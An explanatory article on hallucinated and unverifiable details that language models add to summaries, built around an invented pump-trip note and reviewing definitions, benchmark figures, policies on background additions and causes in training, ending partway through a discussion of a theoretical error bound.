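# Plausible but unverifiable additions in language model output

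## What unverifiable extra content is

When people give language models material to turn into summaries, notes, reports or answers, the output often contains details that the material lacks. Some of these details are true, some are false, and some are impossible for the reader to verify. Researchers call this problem *hallucination*, a broad term for model output that departs from its source or from the facts. Additions that contradict nothing are the hardest to catch, because comparing the output with the source reveals no conflict.

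Here is an invented example. A plant operator leaves this note about a pump that "tripped", meaning that it shut itself down:

> Pump P-204 tripped at 02:10 on 3 March. Operator restarted it at 02:25. No injury.

A manager asks a language model to summarise the note for the monthly report and receives this:

> Centrifugal pump P-204 tripped at 02:10 on 3 March because of overheating. The operator restarted it at 02:25 in line with site procedure. There were no injuries.

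Three details are new. The manager can check the word "centrifugal" in a minute, because the plant's equipment register lists the type of every pump. The manager has no record to check the other two against. Pumps trip for many reasons, and nobody logged this pump's temperature or the alarm that stopped it. The site has a written restart procedure, but nobody recorded which steps the operator took that night. Both details may well be true, and both are what an incident report ought to contain, so a busy reader will probably accept them.

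All three are *unsupported additions*, meaning statements in the output that the source does not state, imply or contradict. The cause and the remark about procedure are also *unverifiable additions*, because no record available to the reader can confirm or refute them. If the model had written that the pump was back in service after fifteen minutes, that would not be an addition, because it follows from the two times in the note.

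### Models, memory and sources

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast collection of text how words follow one another. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages of training. The model first learns to continue text, picking up grammar and many facts as it does so. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, and finally adjust it towards the answers that people rate higher.

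Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes *parametric knowledge* as the knowledge that a model acquires in training and holds in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a small experiment, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave a model called BART the words "The Sun" as the start of a quiz clue, with no document attached. BART completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*, the rest of which can only have come from training.

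In a *source-based task*, such as summarising or note-writing, the output should contain only what a given source supports. The source may be a document, transcript, patient record or table of figures. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) observes that researchers tolerate very little extra content in summaries and in text written from data. They tolerate more in open-ended chat, where the system also has to keep the user engaged.

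*Retrieval-augmented generation* adds a search step before the model answers. Lewis and colleagues, who named the method, split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, their system gave the model the best-matching passages along with the question. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) still describes the method's purpose in much the same way, as helping models answer factual questions that go beyond their training data.

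The retrieved passages become the source, but the model can still draw on its parametric knowledge. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it. A system that can only copy answers from passages would have scored zero in those cases, and they counted the difference as an advantage. It is an advantage in a quiz, but in an incident report the same ability puts an unrequested "centrifugal" into the text.

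### Faithfulness and factuality

*Faithfulness* is agreement between the output and its source, while *factuality* is agreement between the output and the world, whatever the source contains. A statement can be faithful, factual, both or neither.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London.

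- **Faithful and factual:** one system wrote that Goldsmith would contest the mayoral election, which is true and in the article.
- **Factual but unfaithful:** another system dated the election to 2016. The date is right, but the article does not give it. (The BBC's own human-written summary contained the same addition.)
- **Neither:** a third made "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" the new mayor. No such person appears in the article, and no such person won.
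- **Faithful but not factual:** this takes a source with a mistake in it. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) imagines a source that dates Google's founding to 2001. A summary that repeats 2001 is faithful and wrong.

A model that silently corrected the Google date to 1998 would be accurate but unfaithful to the source. Whether users want that correction depends on the task. For example, a historian summarising a faulty document needs the summary to preserve its errors.

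Ji and colleagues note that some researchers take the source itself as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing. They recommend against this, and the distinction is worth keeping for anyone who has to sign a text. Comparing a summary with its source tests only faithfulness, so it does not reveal errors already in the source.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Maynez and colleagues define a hallucination as any stretch of text in a summary that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document do not count. They call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it misrepresents terms from the document, as when a system called Sadiq Khan, the likely Labour candidate in the article, a "former London mayor". They call it *extrinsic* if it adds information that a reader could not directly infer from the document, such as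 "2016" or "Nigel".

Ji and colleagues draw the distinction slightly differently. They call output intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither support nor contradict it. In one of their examples, an article reported that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine had begun, and a summary of it said that China had started such trials. In another, a model given a table of basketball results wrote that Houston had won six of its last seven games. The table did not contain this information, though sports reports contain sentences like it.

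The two definitions usually agree, but they differ on the claim that Khan had once been mayor. The BBC article doesn't rule this out, so the error looks extrinsic by Ji and colleagues' wording. Maynez and colleagues classify it as intrinsic because the system built it from names and offices in the article.

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) follow Ji and colleagues and illustrate both kinds with a single source, in which a man called Deckard can now afford a Nubian goat for his wife, whose name is Iran. "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" is intrinsic. A sentence explaining that the Nubian goat is a British breed is extrinsic, and they treat it as correct. Extrinsic content can therefore be true, though most of it was false in the 2020 study. Ji and colleagues grant that true background can make a text more informative,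 but they report that most of the literature treats it with caution because the reader cannot verify it from the source.

In the pump summary all three additions are extrinsic. An intrinsic error would be a restart time of 02:10, or an injured operator.

### One word, several meanings

The older definitions no longer hold everywhere. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces the history. "Hallucination" first meant a machine translation unrelated to its source sentence, then any unsupported content in a summary. Later, as people began asking models questions with no document attached, it came to mean almost any confident falsehood, and the meaning of "extrinsic" changed with it.

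The sharpest break with earlier usage is in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination whose second author led the 2022 survey. *HalluLens* defines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's *training data*. Intrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the input, and now includes content that the input merely fails to support. Under these definitions, a false statement may not count as a hallucination. For example, a model whose training ended in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host. After the Paris games that is wrong, but it matches the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for output that contradicts either the training data or external reality, which comes close to plain falsehood.

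The pump summary shows how much hangs on the choice:

| Work | What "extrinsic" covers | Where "because of overheating" falls |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Information a reader could not directly infer from the source | Extrinsic |
| Ji and colleagues | Content the source neither supports nor contradicts | Extrinsic |
| Bang and colleagues | Content inconsistent with the training data | Intrinsic, because the note does not support it |
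| Kalai and colleagues | Content that contradicts the training data or reality | Extrinsic only if false, which nobody can establish |

The literature is less consistent than the table suggests. Bang and colleagues also write that the input can neither support nor refute an extrinsic hallucination, and "overheating" fits that description too. Huang and colleagues define extrinsic hallucination in one survey as content that the source cannot verify, and a few pages later as content that neither the source nor external knowledge bases can verify. Under the second definition, "centrifugal" would not count as an extrinsic hallucination. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues for extrinsic hallucinations but calls them "unverifiable fabrications", which omits the point that they may be true. Some papers still use the original sense, including Alansari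 and Luqman (2025), *Large Language Models Hallucination*, and *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026).

Researchers also disagree about whether an uncheckable statement is an error. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "genuine hallucination" for claims that no credible source can verify, so the overheating would count but the centrifugal pump would not. Liu, Gangal and colleagues would label a claim "unknown" if nobody can evaluate it, and would not automatically call it a hallucination. The scoring rules of *LongNovel* (2026), a test built on summaries of novels, accept any cause that a summary gives, whether direct, indirect or root. Read literally, these rules would accept the overheating.

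A hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which definition of hallucination was used. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the same problem with comparing rates between studies. Some datasets avoid this problem with plainer labels. RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the hallucinations, uses the labels "baseless information" and "evidence conflict", as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports. These labels don't depend on assumptions about the training data, which few readers could inspect.

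### Why a detail resists checking

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) call a claim verifiable if someone could plausibly prove it true or false. Professional fact-checkers encounter many claims that don't meet this definition, and their experience also applies to model output. A claim may be unverifiable because the records are inadequate, because the reader can't access them, or because the wording is unclear.

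**No record exists.** Nobody measured the pump's temperature, so there is no reading to check the overheating against. The annotation rules of *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) allow for such claims, giving personal experience as an example, and let annotators submit an empty list of evidence. A claim with no record can sometimes still be checked. *The Case for Assessing Claim Difficulty in Automatic Fact-Checking* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2021) discusses the claim that over 300,000 slaveholders fought in the Union army. The claim appeared to have no direct source, but the fact-checking site PolitiFact rejected it after consulting historians and comparing historical data. The manager could likewise ask the operator about the pump, at least while the operator remembers.

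**The record exists, but the reader can't access it.** If the pump summary goes to an insurer who has no access to the equipment register, the insurer can't verify "centrifugal", even though the manager could easily check it. Sources for public claims can also be hard to access. Singh and colleagues examined 400 of the sources that PolitiFact relies on, looking for obstacles to automated reading, and found 21 inaccessible and another 11 behind a paywall.

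**The statement is too vague to test.** *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web, labels such statements "Claim Too Vague" and gives the example that Ohio is the best state. *AFaCTA* (2024) gives the example "Birmingham is small", which doesn't specify a standard for "small". The line between vague and testable statements is not sharp. *AFaCTA* also considers a politician's promise that the roads would be the envy of the nation, and concludes that a checker could test it by comparing the roads with those of other states. If the model had written that the operator responded "promptly", the manager could not judge that word without a standard for restarts, even knowing that the delay was fifteen minutes.

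An addition can be unverifiable for more than one of these reasons. "In line with site procedure" is hard to check because there is no record of what the operator did, and because the phrase doesn't specify which procedure or whether the operator followed every step. The distinction matters in practice because a reader can request a register entry but cannot obtain a temperature reading that nobody took.

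### When the model has no source

Many people ask a question without supplying a source text. The model then answers entirely from parametric knowledge, and the idea of an unsupported addition no longer applies because there is no source for the content to go beyond. The answer can only be tested for factuality.

Anyone with the operator's note can spot the three additions in a few seconds without knowing anything about pumps. A reader without a source can't tell additions from the rest of the text, and has to check every statement against some outside record. Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a wrong title. Kalai could see the errors at once, but a stranger reading any one of those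 answers would have had no reason to doubt it.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) measured the effect by having gpt-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles without any source to work from. A second model then broke articles into short claims and compared each claim with evidence. For subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted only 1.2%, and neither supported nor refuted the remaining 30.5%.

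The comparison used only the Wikipedia article on the subject, so the unsettled group, nearly a third of the claims, could include some that a specialist book would settle. But a reader with little time who checked only that article would be in the same position as the checking model, and would find about 25 claims that the article doesn't settle for every one that it shows to be false.

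## Deciding which additions to allow

The manager who receives the pump summary checks the equipment register and finds that "centrifugal" is correct, although the operator's note doesn't mention it. Someone has to decide whether such an addition is an error, preferably before anyone writes the summary, because the decision determines what a checker needs. If every unsupported statement is an error, the checker needs only the note. If true additions are acceptable, the checker also needs the register, and checking the statement about overheating would require evidence that doesn't exist.

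In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) turn the distinction between faithfulness and factuality into two formal rules. Here, R ⊨ c means that the reference text R gives enough evidence for a claim c in the answer.

- Faithfulness rule: the answer fails if it contains any claim c for which R ⊭ c.
- Correctness rule: the answer fails if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific claim, such as a name, date or number, that is untrue.

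The rules give the same result for a correct answer that adds nothing, an answer that contradicts the reference, and a correct answer with a false detail attached. Their results differ only when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks, such as "centrifugal." "Because of overheating" fails the faithfulness rule, but the correctness rule can't be applied to it because nobody can say whether it is true.

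The choice affects measured error rates. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers to general-knowledge questions and had both people and seven language models label them. The people used the correctness rule. For most pairings of judge and answering model, the judge's labels matched the human labels better when its prompt was based on correctness than when it was based on faithfulness. With the faithfulness prompt, judges tended to flag correct answers for saying too much, because the reference answers in these datasets are so short that almost any elaboration goes beyond them. Valjakka and colleagues object to faithfulness only for questions of this kind, and accept that it is often the right target for summaries.

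### Three positions

The strict position is that a source-based text should contain only what its source supports. Anyone with the source can then check the whole text without establishing what is true. The strict rule also keeps clear who reported what. The operator reported a trip and a restart, and nobody reported a cause, but a reader who finds a cause in the monthly report will assume somebody investigated. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) applies a similar rule to descriptions of images. Its annotators mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the photograph shows an ordinary tropical beach, even though the beach may well be in Thailand.

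Even a strict rule has to specify how much a reader may infer. The same instructions allow "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, an inference that requires some knowledge of Paris. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President without connecting the two. They would count "President Obama" in a summary of that article as a hallucination, though many editors would find that absurd.

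A second position is that true background information is welcome. Maynez and colleagues take this view, pointing out that people naturally draw on what they know when they summarise. A good sports report shows an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience has to reflect what that audience needs. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of an article on migration that refers only to "Mr Juncker", whom a model's summary called "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Both additions are true, and a reader who doesn't follow European politics needs them. But somebody has to establish that an addition is true before welcoming it, which is easy for Juncker's job title but impossible for the pump's temperature.

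The third position allows background if the text labels it as such. For example, the summary could say that the pump, "a centrifugal type according to the equipment register", tripped at 02:10. The reader gets the extra fact, can see that it didn't come from the operator, and knows where to check it. The labels make the text longer, and the writer must notice every addition in order to label it.

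The mark should name a source. A hedge such as "probably because of overheating" shows that the cause is uncertain but gives the reader nowhere to check it. Similarly, under the annotation rules in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, annotators ignore expressions of uncertainty and judge whether the image supports the underlying claim. Requiring every marked addition to name its source would allow "centrifugal" but exclude the claim about overheating.

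### How often additions were true in early systems

If nearly all additions were true, the lenient positions would let few errors through. Two early studies measured how often additions were true, and their results appear to contradict each other. The systems they tested are now obsolete, but the reasons the results differ are still relevant to interpreting a hallucination rate.

Both studies used XSum, a collection of BBC news articles. Each article's introductory sentence is the "summary", and the rest of the article is the "source". The journalist may not repeat a first name or date from the introduction in the rest of the article, so many summaries contain facts that their sources lack.

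For 500 of these articles, Maynez and colleagues had three annotators examine the journalist's summary and one summary from each of four automatic systems. They counted a summary as containing an addition only if all three annotators marked the same word. By this measure, 73.1% of the journalists' summaries contained extrinsic additions, a higher share than for any of the four systems. A strict rule against such additions would therefore reject most of the journalists' summaries. The researchers assumed the journalists' additions were true and did not check them.

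Annotators checked the systems' additions and could use Wikipedia and Google to do so. The best system, built on a pretrained model called BERT, produced hallucinations of some kind in 73.1% of its summaries (the match with the journalists' figure is a coincidence). Of all its summaries, 7.8% contained hallucinations but were true. About 89% of its hallucinated summaries were therefore wrong, which the paper reports as "over 90%". For the system with the fewest true additions, the figure was about 97%.

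Maynez and colleagues still favoured allowing true additions. Their argument was about what a good summary may contain, so the error rate of the systems of 2020 doesn't contradict it. But for a user of those systems, that error rate would have been reason enough to disallow additions.

Cao and colleagues reported a much more favourable figure the following year. They extracted 2,838 *entities* (names, places, dates and numbers) from 800 XSum summaries written by BART, a newer model. The source articles supported 67.7% of the entities, while 15.5% were true additions and 14.8% were untrue ones. The researchers set aside the remaining 1.9%, where the model had misused something from the article. Just over half of the added entities were therefore true, even though the researchers counted an entity as untrue if they found nothing online to confirm or refute it. They used the labels to build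 a detector that compares how probable an entity is with and without the article.

The gap between one in ten and one in two is probably due mainly to the unit of counting. One system in the 2020 study gave the right year for the London mayoral election but named an MP, "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. Cao and colleagues' method would count one true addition and one false one. Maynez and colleagues judged each summary as a whole, so a single false detail made it wrong.

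The studies also counted different things. Maynez and colleagues included any unsupported words, whereas Cao and colleagues included only entities, such as names, places, dates and numbers, so they would not have counted "because of overheating". Names and dates are also the additions that a web search can most easily confirm, so the 50% figure can't be applied to causes, motives or judgements.

The model also changed, and BART may have been better at recalling facts. Excluding the misused details probably explains little of the difference, because in the 2020 results the best system's share of true summaries is about 10% whether one counts all hallucinations or only the extrinsic ones.

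Neither study shows how often a current model's additions are true. Even if half of them were, a reader who accepted additions without checking them would be wrong about half the time.

### Plausible guesses and "benign" additions

As models got larger, many of their unsupported additions became harder to classify as errors. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) studied summaries of everyday conversations by GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B. In one conversation, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late, and they argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". Nobody in the conversation says so, but most readers would assume the same.

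Ferracane and colleagues call this *circumstantial inference*, meaning that the source contains clues to a statement but no direct evidence for it. Such inferences made up about 38% of the errors in the two models' summaries and only 1% of the errors in BART's. These are shares of errors. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency of any kind, including circumstantial inferences. The annotators had instructions to accept common knowledge and logical inference, so the 38% consists of guesses that went further. One author, a linguist, sorted the errors into types, and another person might have classified some of them differently.

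Ferracane and colleagues partly defend these guesses. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Two parents don't tell each other that Johnny is their son, so a summary of their conversation for an outsider may have to add that fact.

But the clues often fit more than one explanation. In another of their examples, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey" and the summary describes Peyton as a daughter, but people also call their partners "honey". Ferracane and colleagues add that the stakes depend on the setting. For example, they consider inferring diabetes from a patient's talk about blood sugar more serious than inferring a family tie. The pump's overheating is the same type of guess.

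*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate acceptable hallucinations from unacceptable ones in its labels. Annotators examined summaries by ten models and could give a doubtful passage one of three labels. "Questionable" means that people might disagree about whether the passage is a hallucination. "Benign" means that it clearly is one, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or even welcome it. "Unwanted" covers the remaining hallucinations, both contradictions and unsupported additions. Each summary takes the worst label given to any part of it.

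The ranking of models depends on which labels count as errors. The table gives the share of each model's summaries that fail under each rule, with the model's rank out of ten in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1st) | 52.5% (1st) | 65.6% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% (2nd) | 54.1% (2nd) | 62.3% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4th) | 62.3% (5th) | 83.6% (joint 7th) |
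| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% (5th) | 59.0% (4th) | 65.6% (joint 2nd) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth to joint seventh because it often made additions that the annotators considered harmless. A buyer who wanted helpful background and a buyer who wanted strict summaries would draw opposite conclusions about Claude and Gemini from the same data. The percentages are high because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so they don't measure error rates in ordinary use.

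The tolerant labels also reduced agreement between the annotators. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.748 for the "consistent" and "unwanted" labels alone. It fell to 0.679 when benign summaries were grouped with the consistent ones, and to 0.58 with "questionable" as a separate category. These figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

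Their examples suggest why. One source says that the writer ate a lot for lunch, and the "benign" summary says that overeating causes obesity. That is true, but readers probably wouldn't want it added. Another source discusses the director and writers of *Finding Dory*, and the summary calls it a film, which the annotators marked as benign. A third reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries as of 22 February 2020. The summary calls them cases of "the disease", which the annotators marked as unwanted because the source doesn't mention a disease. But anyone who remembers that month could infer the disease at least as easily as they could recognize *Finding Dory* as a film.

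Bao and colleagues give "Joe Biden" as an example of a benign addition when the source says "President Biden", but Ferracane and colleagues list "Joe Biden" as an error when the speaker said only "Biden".

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, criticise "benign" as too vague and replace it with a test that doesn't depend on the reader's taste. They call a sentence *Out-Dependent* if the document alone does not support it but the document together with outside knowledge does. Annotators who use this label must cite a reliable web page. In one example, an article says Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986, and a summary says he won the Masters six times. A golf fan would see this as a paraphrase, but other readers would need to look up what the jacket means.

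Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models, including GPT-5. Even with background counted separately as "Out-Dependent", about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinations. The decision about background would change the status of the Out-Dependent sentences, which averaged about 9% across the models.

Their test has two limits for workplace documents. First, it counts everyday knowledge of the language as part of the document, but specialists and outsiders have different everyday language. An engineer reads "tripped" as "shut itself down", but a new manager might have to look that up. Second, the annotators searched the public web, where they would not find a plant's equipment register, so they would have had to label "centrifugal" as *Fabricated*, the category for any addition that neither the document nor outside knowledge supports. An organisation that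 adopts the test needs to list its own registers and databases as permitted evidence.

### Whether strict checking is unfair to human writers

Given the BBC figures, a strict rule might penalise good writing. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues argue this in a June 2026 paper that compares human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. They argue that when people go beyond the source, they more often do so deliberately, to give context, whereas models more often fabricate. A checker that uses only the source counts both as hallucination, so it would make people look worse than they are.

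If this effect were general, people's summaries should score badly wherever the checker sees only the source. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested this by switching off web search and scoring every summary with four automatic methods that split a text into claims and look for support. The scores are roughly the share of claims that the source supports.

| Material | Human summaries | Average of five models |
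|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | 0.843 | 0.780 |
| News reports on the same event | 0.816 | 0.751 |
| Recorded scientific talks | 0.798 | 0.734 |
| EU legislation | 0.850 | 0.787 |
| Research papers, for general readers | 0.689 | 0.741 |

People still scored higher than the models on four of the five collections, by about 0.06 each time. They scored lower only on the research papers, where the human "summaries" are news articles for readers without a scientific background. This was also the only collection for which the prompt invited the models to explain technical terms, while the other four prompts told them not to introduce information from outside the source. Source-only checking therefore seems to penalise explanation, but these results don't show a general bias against human writers.

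When the researchers restored web search, the human score on the research papers recovered to about the level of the other collections. They conclude that the writers had added accurate background. That is plausible, but the human texts are published news articles, so a web search could return the article being tested, or a copy of it, which would then confirm its own claims. The description of the search setup doesn't mention a filter to prevent this.

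The claim about intentions has less support. Nobody asked the writers why they had added material or labelled additions as deliberate or accidental. In a small case study, the five models wrote abstracts of the paper itself and made eight errors. One was an invented range of scores for a single method, and another was a claim that two particular models were the most alike. These look more like fabrication than helpful context, but eight errors about one paper can't establish a general difference between models and people.

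The paper also uses "faithfulness" loosely in its human ratings. Annotators first checked each claim against the source, but could then accept widely known facts from Wikipedia or other credible references. A summary could therefore get full marks for faithfulness while containing facts that weren't in its source.

The research papers differed from the other collections, so a rule on additions has to fit the kind of document. Strict checking suits a summary of legislation but gives misleading results for an explanation aimed at the public.

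### Setting the rule before anyone writes

Liu, Gangal and colleagues argue that nobody can judge whether something is a hallucination until the task specifies what counts as the truth and what happens when sources conflict. For a summary of a company's earnings report, they specify that the article is complete and authoritative and that outside knowledge may not override it. Most requests for a summary specify neither, so the writer, human or model, has to guess. Four questions help to settle both points.

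1. **What is the document for?** An explanation for newcomers needs definitions and context, and a text without them fails at its job. A report of what happened needs the events, and background that the reader didn't ask for can pass for a finding.

2. **Who will rely on it, and for what?** If a friend reads that Johnny is Greg and Betsy's son and it turns out that he is a nephew, little follows. An insurer might settle a claim on the strength of "because of overheating". The more a reader's decision depends on a statement, the stronger the case for the strict rule.

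3. **Will it become a record?** Records turn into sources. Suppose someone uses the twelve monthly reports to write the plant's annual review. "Because of overheating" is now in the source, so the review can repeat it and pass any test of faithfulness. By then the operator may have left, and the original note may be hard to find. An addition that would be harmless in a passing email can do lasting damage in a file.

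4. **Can the reader check it?** The person to consider is the one who receives the text, not the one who writes it. The manager has the equipment register and the insurer doesn't. Short sources need particular care. Bao and colleagues looked at a sample of hallucinations in summaries of short passages and found that models often added information that was hard to validate even with outside knowledge. The pump note is three sentences long.

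The strict rule is the safer default if the text will become a record or someone will base an important decision on it. Marked background suits a text that has to explain something to readers who can look up the sources it cites. Unmarked background is reasonable where mistakes would do little harm and readers could easily find them, as with Mr Juncker's first name in a news digest.

Additions that nobody can verify don't fit any of these positions well. The strict rule excludes them, the lenient one requires somebody to know that they are true, and marking them requires naming a source. An exception is easiest to justify in casual conversation, where a guess like "their son" makes a summary easier to follow and does little harm if it is wrong.

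The prompts that Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues gave their models show how specific a written rule can be. The prompt for EU legislation forbids legal interpretations, cross-references and comparisons that the document doesn't contain. The one for research papers allows a short definition in brackets when a technical term first appears, but tells the model to keep every "may" and "suggests". For the monthly report on the pump, the rule might read:

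> Describe what happened using only the operator's note. You may add the type of pump from the equipment register if you name the register as the source. Do not give a cause or say whether anyone followed procedure unless that information is in the note. If the note gives no cause, write "cause not recorded". If the note and the register conflict, report both versions.

Such a rule is worth trying on a few texts before relying on it. Bao and colleagues had their annotators label 30 summaries as a pilot and learned that many of the sports articles required knowledge of European sports terms that the annotators lacked. Two people who each mark the additions in the same five reports and then compare their marks will find similar gaps in their own rule in about an hour.

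## Why models add details the source lacks

Much of what happens in training works against a written rule limiting additions. Researchers have proposed several causes for these additions, and more than one may be right. The evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from models answering questions without a source. It therefore explains errors in such answers, like a wrong birthday, better than it explains details added to what a source says, like "because of overheating".

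### Examples that go beyond their sources

A model trained on pairs of articles and summaries learns to imitate the summaries. If the journalists who wrote them often added a first name or date that the article lacks, training pushes the model to add one too, whether or not it has any way of getting it right.

Cao and colleagues tested this on XSum, the collection of BBC articles. They called an article-summary pair "noisy" if the summary contained an entity (a name, place, date or number) that did not appear in the article. About 150,000 pairs were noisy and about 50,000 were clean. They trained copies of BART on 50,000 pairs each, varying the share of noisy ones. The share of true entities in the models' summaries fell as the share of noisy pairs rose. A second model, PEGASUS, showed the same pattern.

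The models trained on noisier data also scored higher on ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. When a model adds a plausible first name, it will sometimes match the one the journalist used, which raises its score. A developer who chose training data by ROUGE alone would have picked the data that made the problem worse.

Cao and colleagues also investigated where BART had learned its true additions. They trained one model on XSum and another on a collection from CNN and the Daily Mail, then compared the probabilities the two models gave each addition. Many additions were likely under the first model but unlikely under the second. For the additions with the largest differences, the researchers looked up the ten most similar training articles in each collection. The added name or date appeared an average of 2.19 times in the XSum examples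 and 0.77 times in the others. BART had apparently learned many of these facts from the summarisation examples rather than from its earlier general training.

This experiment is good evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed the data and the output changed with it. One weakness is that they used an automatic classifier to identify which entities were true, and it was right about 91% of the time on a labelled test set. Another is that the experiment dates from 2021, when developers trained a summariser on one collection of examples. Current models learn from a much broader mixture, so the result shows that the mechanism exists but not how much it contributes to the details they add.

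### How stored knowledge mixes with the source

When a model writes a summary, the source and the knowledge stored in its parameters together determine the probability of each next word. Cao and colleagues separated the two influences by calculating two probabilities for every entity. In the formulas, e is the entity, c is the rest of the summary, and S is the source.

- **Prior probability:** p_prior(e) = P(e | c), the probability that a model without the source would fill the gap with e.
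- **Posterior probability:** p_post(e) = P(e | c, S), the same probability for a model that has the source.

If the entity has several parts, its probability is the product of each part's probability given the parts before it: P(e₁ | c, S) × P(e₂ | e₁, c, S), and so on.

One summary named "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" when the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker". With the name removed, the summary begins "___ has set out his proposals for dealing with the migrant crisis". Cao and colleagues don't give the probabilities for this example, so the numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

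| Part of the phrase | Without the article | With the article |
|---|---|---|
| "European Commission President" | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| "Jean-Claude", after the title | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| "Juncker", after the rest | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Whole phrase (product) | 0.10 | 0.66 |

Without the article, the gap could hold a German chancellor or an earlier Commission president. The surname "Juncker" in the article identifies the right person, because it appeared beside that title and first name in the model's training data. The article therefore raises the probability of words it doesn't contain. It would lower the probability of "French President François Hollande", since nothing in it points to Hollande.

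The mean posterior probability was 0.763 for entities that the article supported, 0.599 for true additions and 0.133 for untrue ones. Probability therefore helped to separate true additions from untrue ones, but it did little to separate facts in the article from true facts the model supplied from memory. The most useful clue for that was whether the entity's words appeared in the article.

In a three-way test, the classifier recognised only 56% of the untrue additions, so many false details had fairly high probabilities. The measure doesn't cover causes, but the same reasoning may also apply to them. Overheating is a familiar reason for a pump to trip, so its prior probability is presumably high, and nothing in a three-sentence note would lower it.

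### Rare facts and a floor on errors

The mixture explains how an addition gets into a text. Separate research on why so many facts from memory are wrong starts from a proof. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, which don't. For example, a model can learn to add numbers it has never seen together, but it has no rule for working out a stranger's birthday.

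New text regularly contains arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, that were not in the training data. A model that predicts text well has to assign some probability to statements of such facts, even though its training data doesn't show which ones are true. When the model generates these statements, most are false, because a person has only one true birthday and 364 other dates are possible.

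The size of the reserve can be estimated with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once. About a fifth of future sightings should then be of species that are not yet in the log. Applied to a training set of n facts, the same reasoning gives Kalai and Vempala's bound, which holds with at least 99% probability if unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true:

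> hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen exactly once ÷ n) − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

*Miscalibration* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in real text. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the bound counts statements by meaning. A birthday that fifty websites word differently therefore does not count as seen only once.

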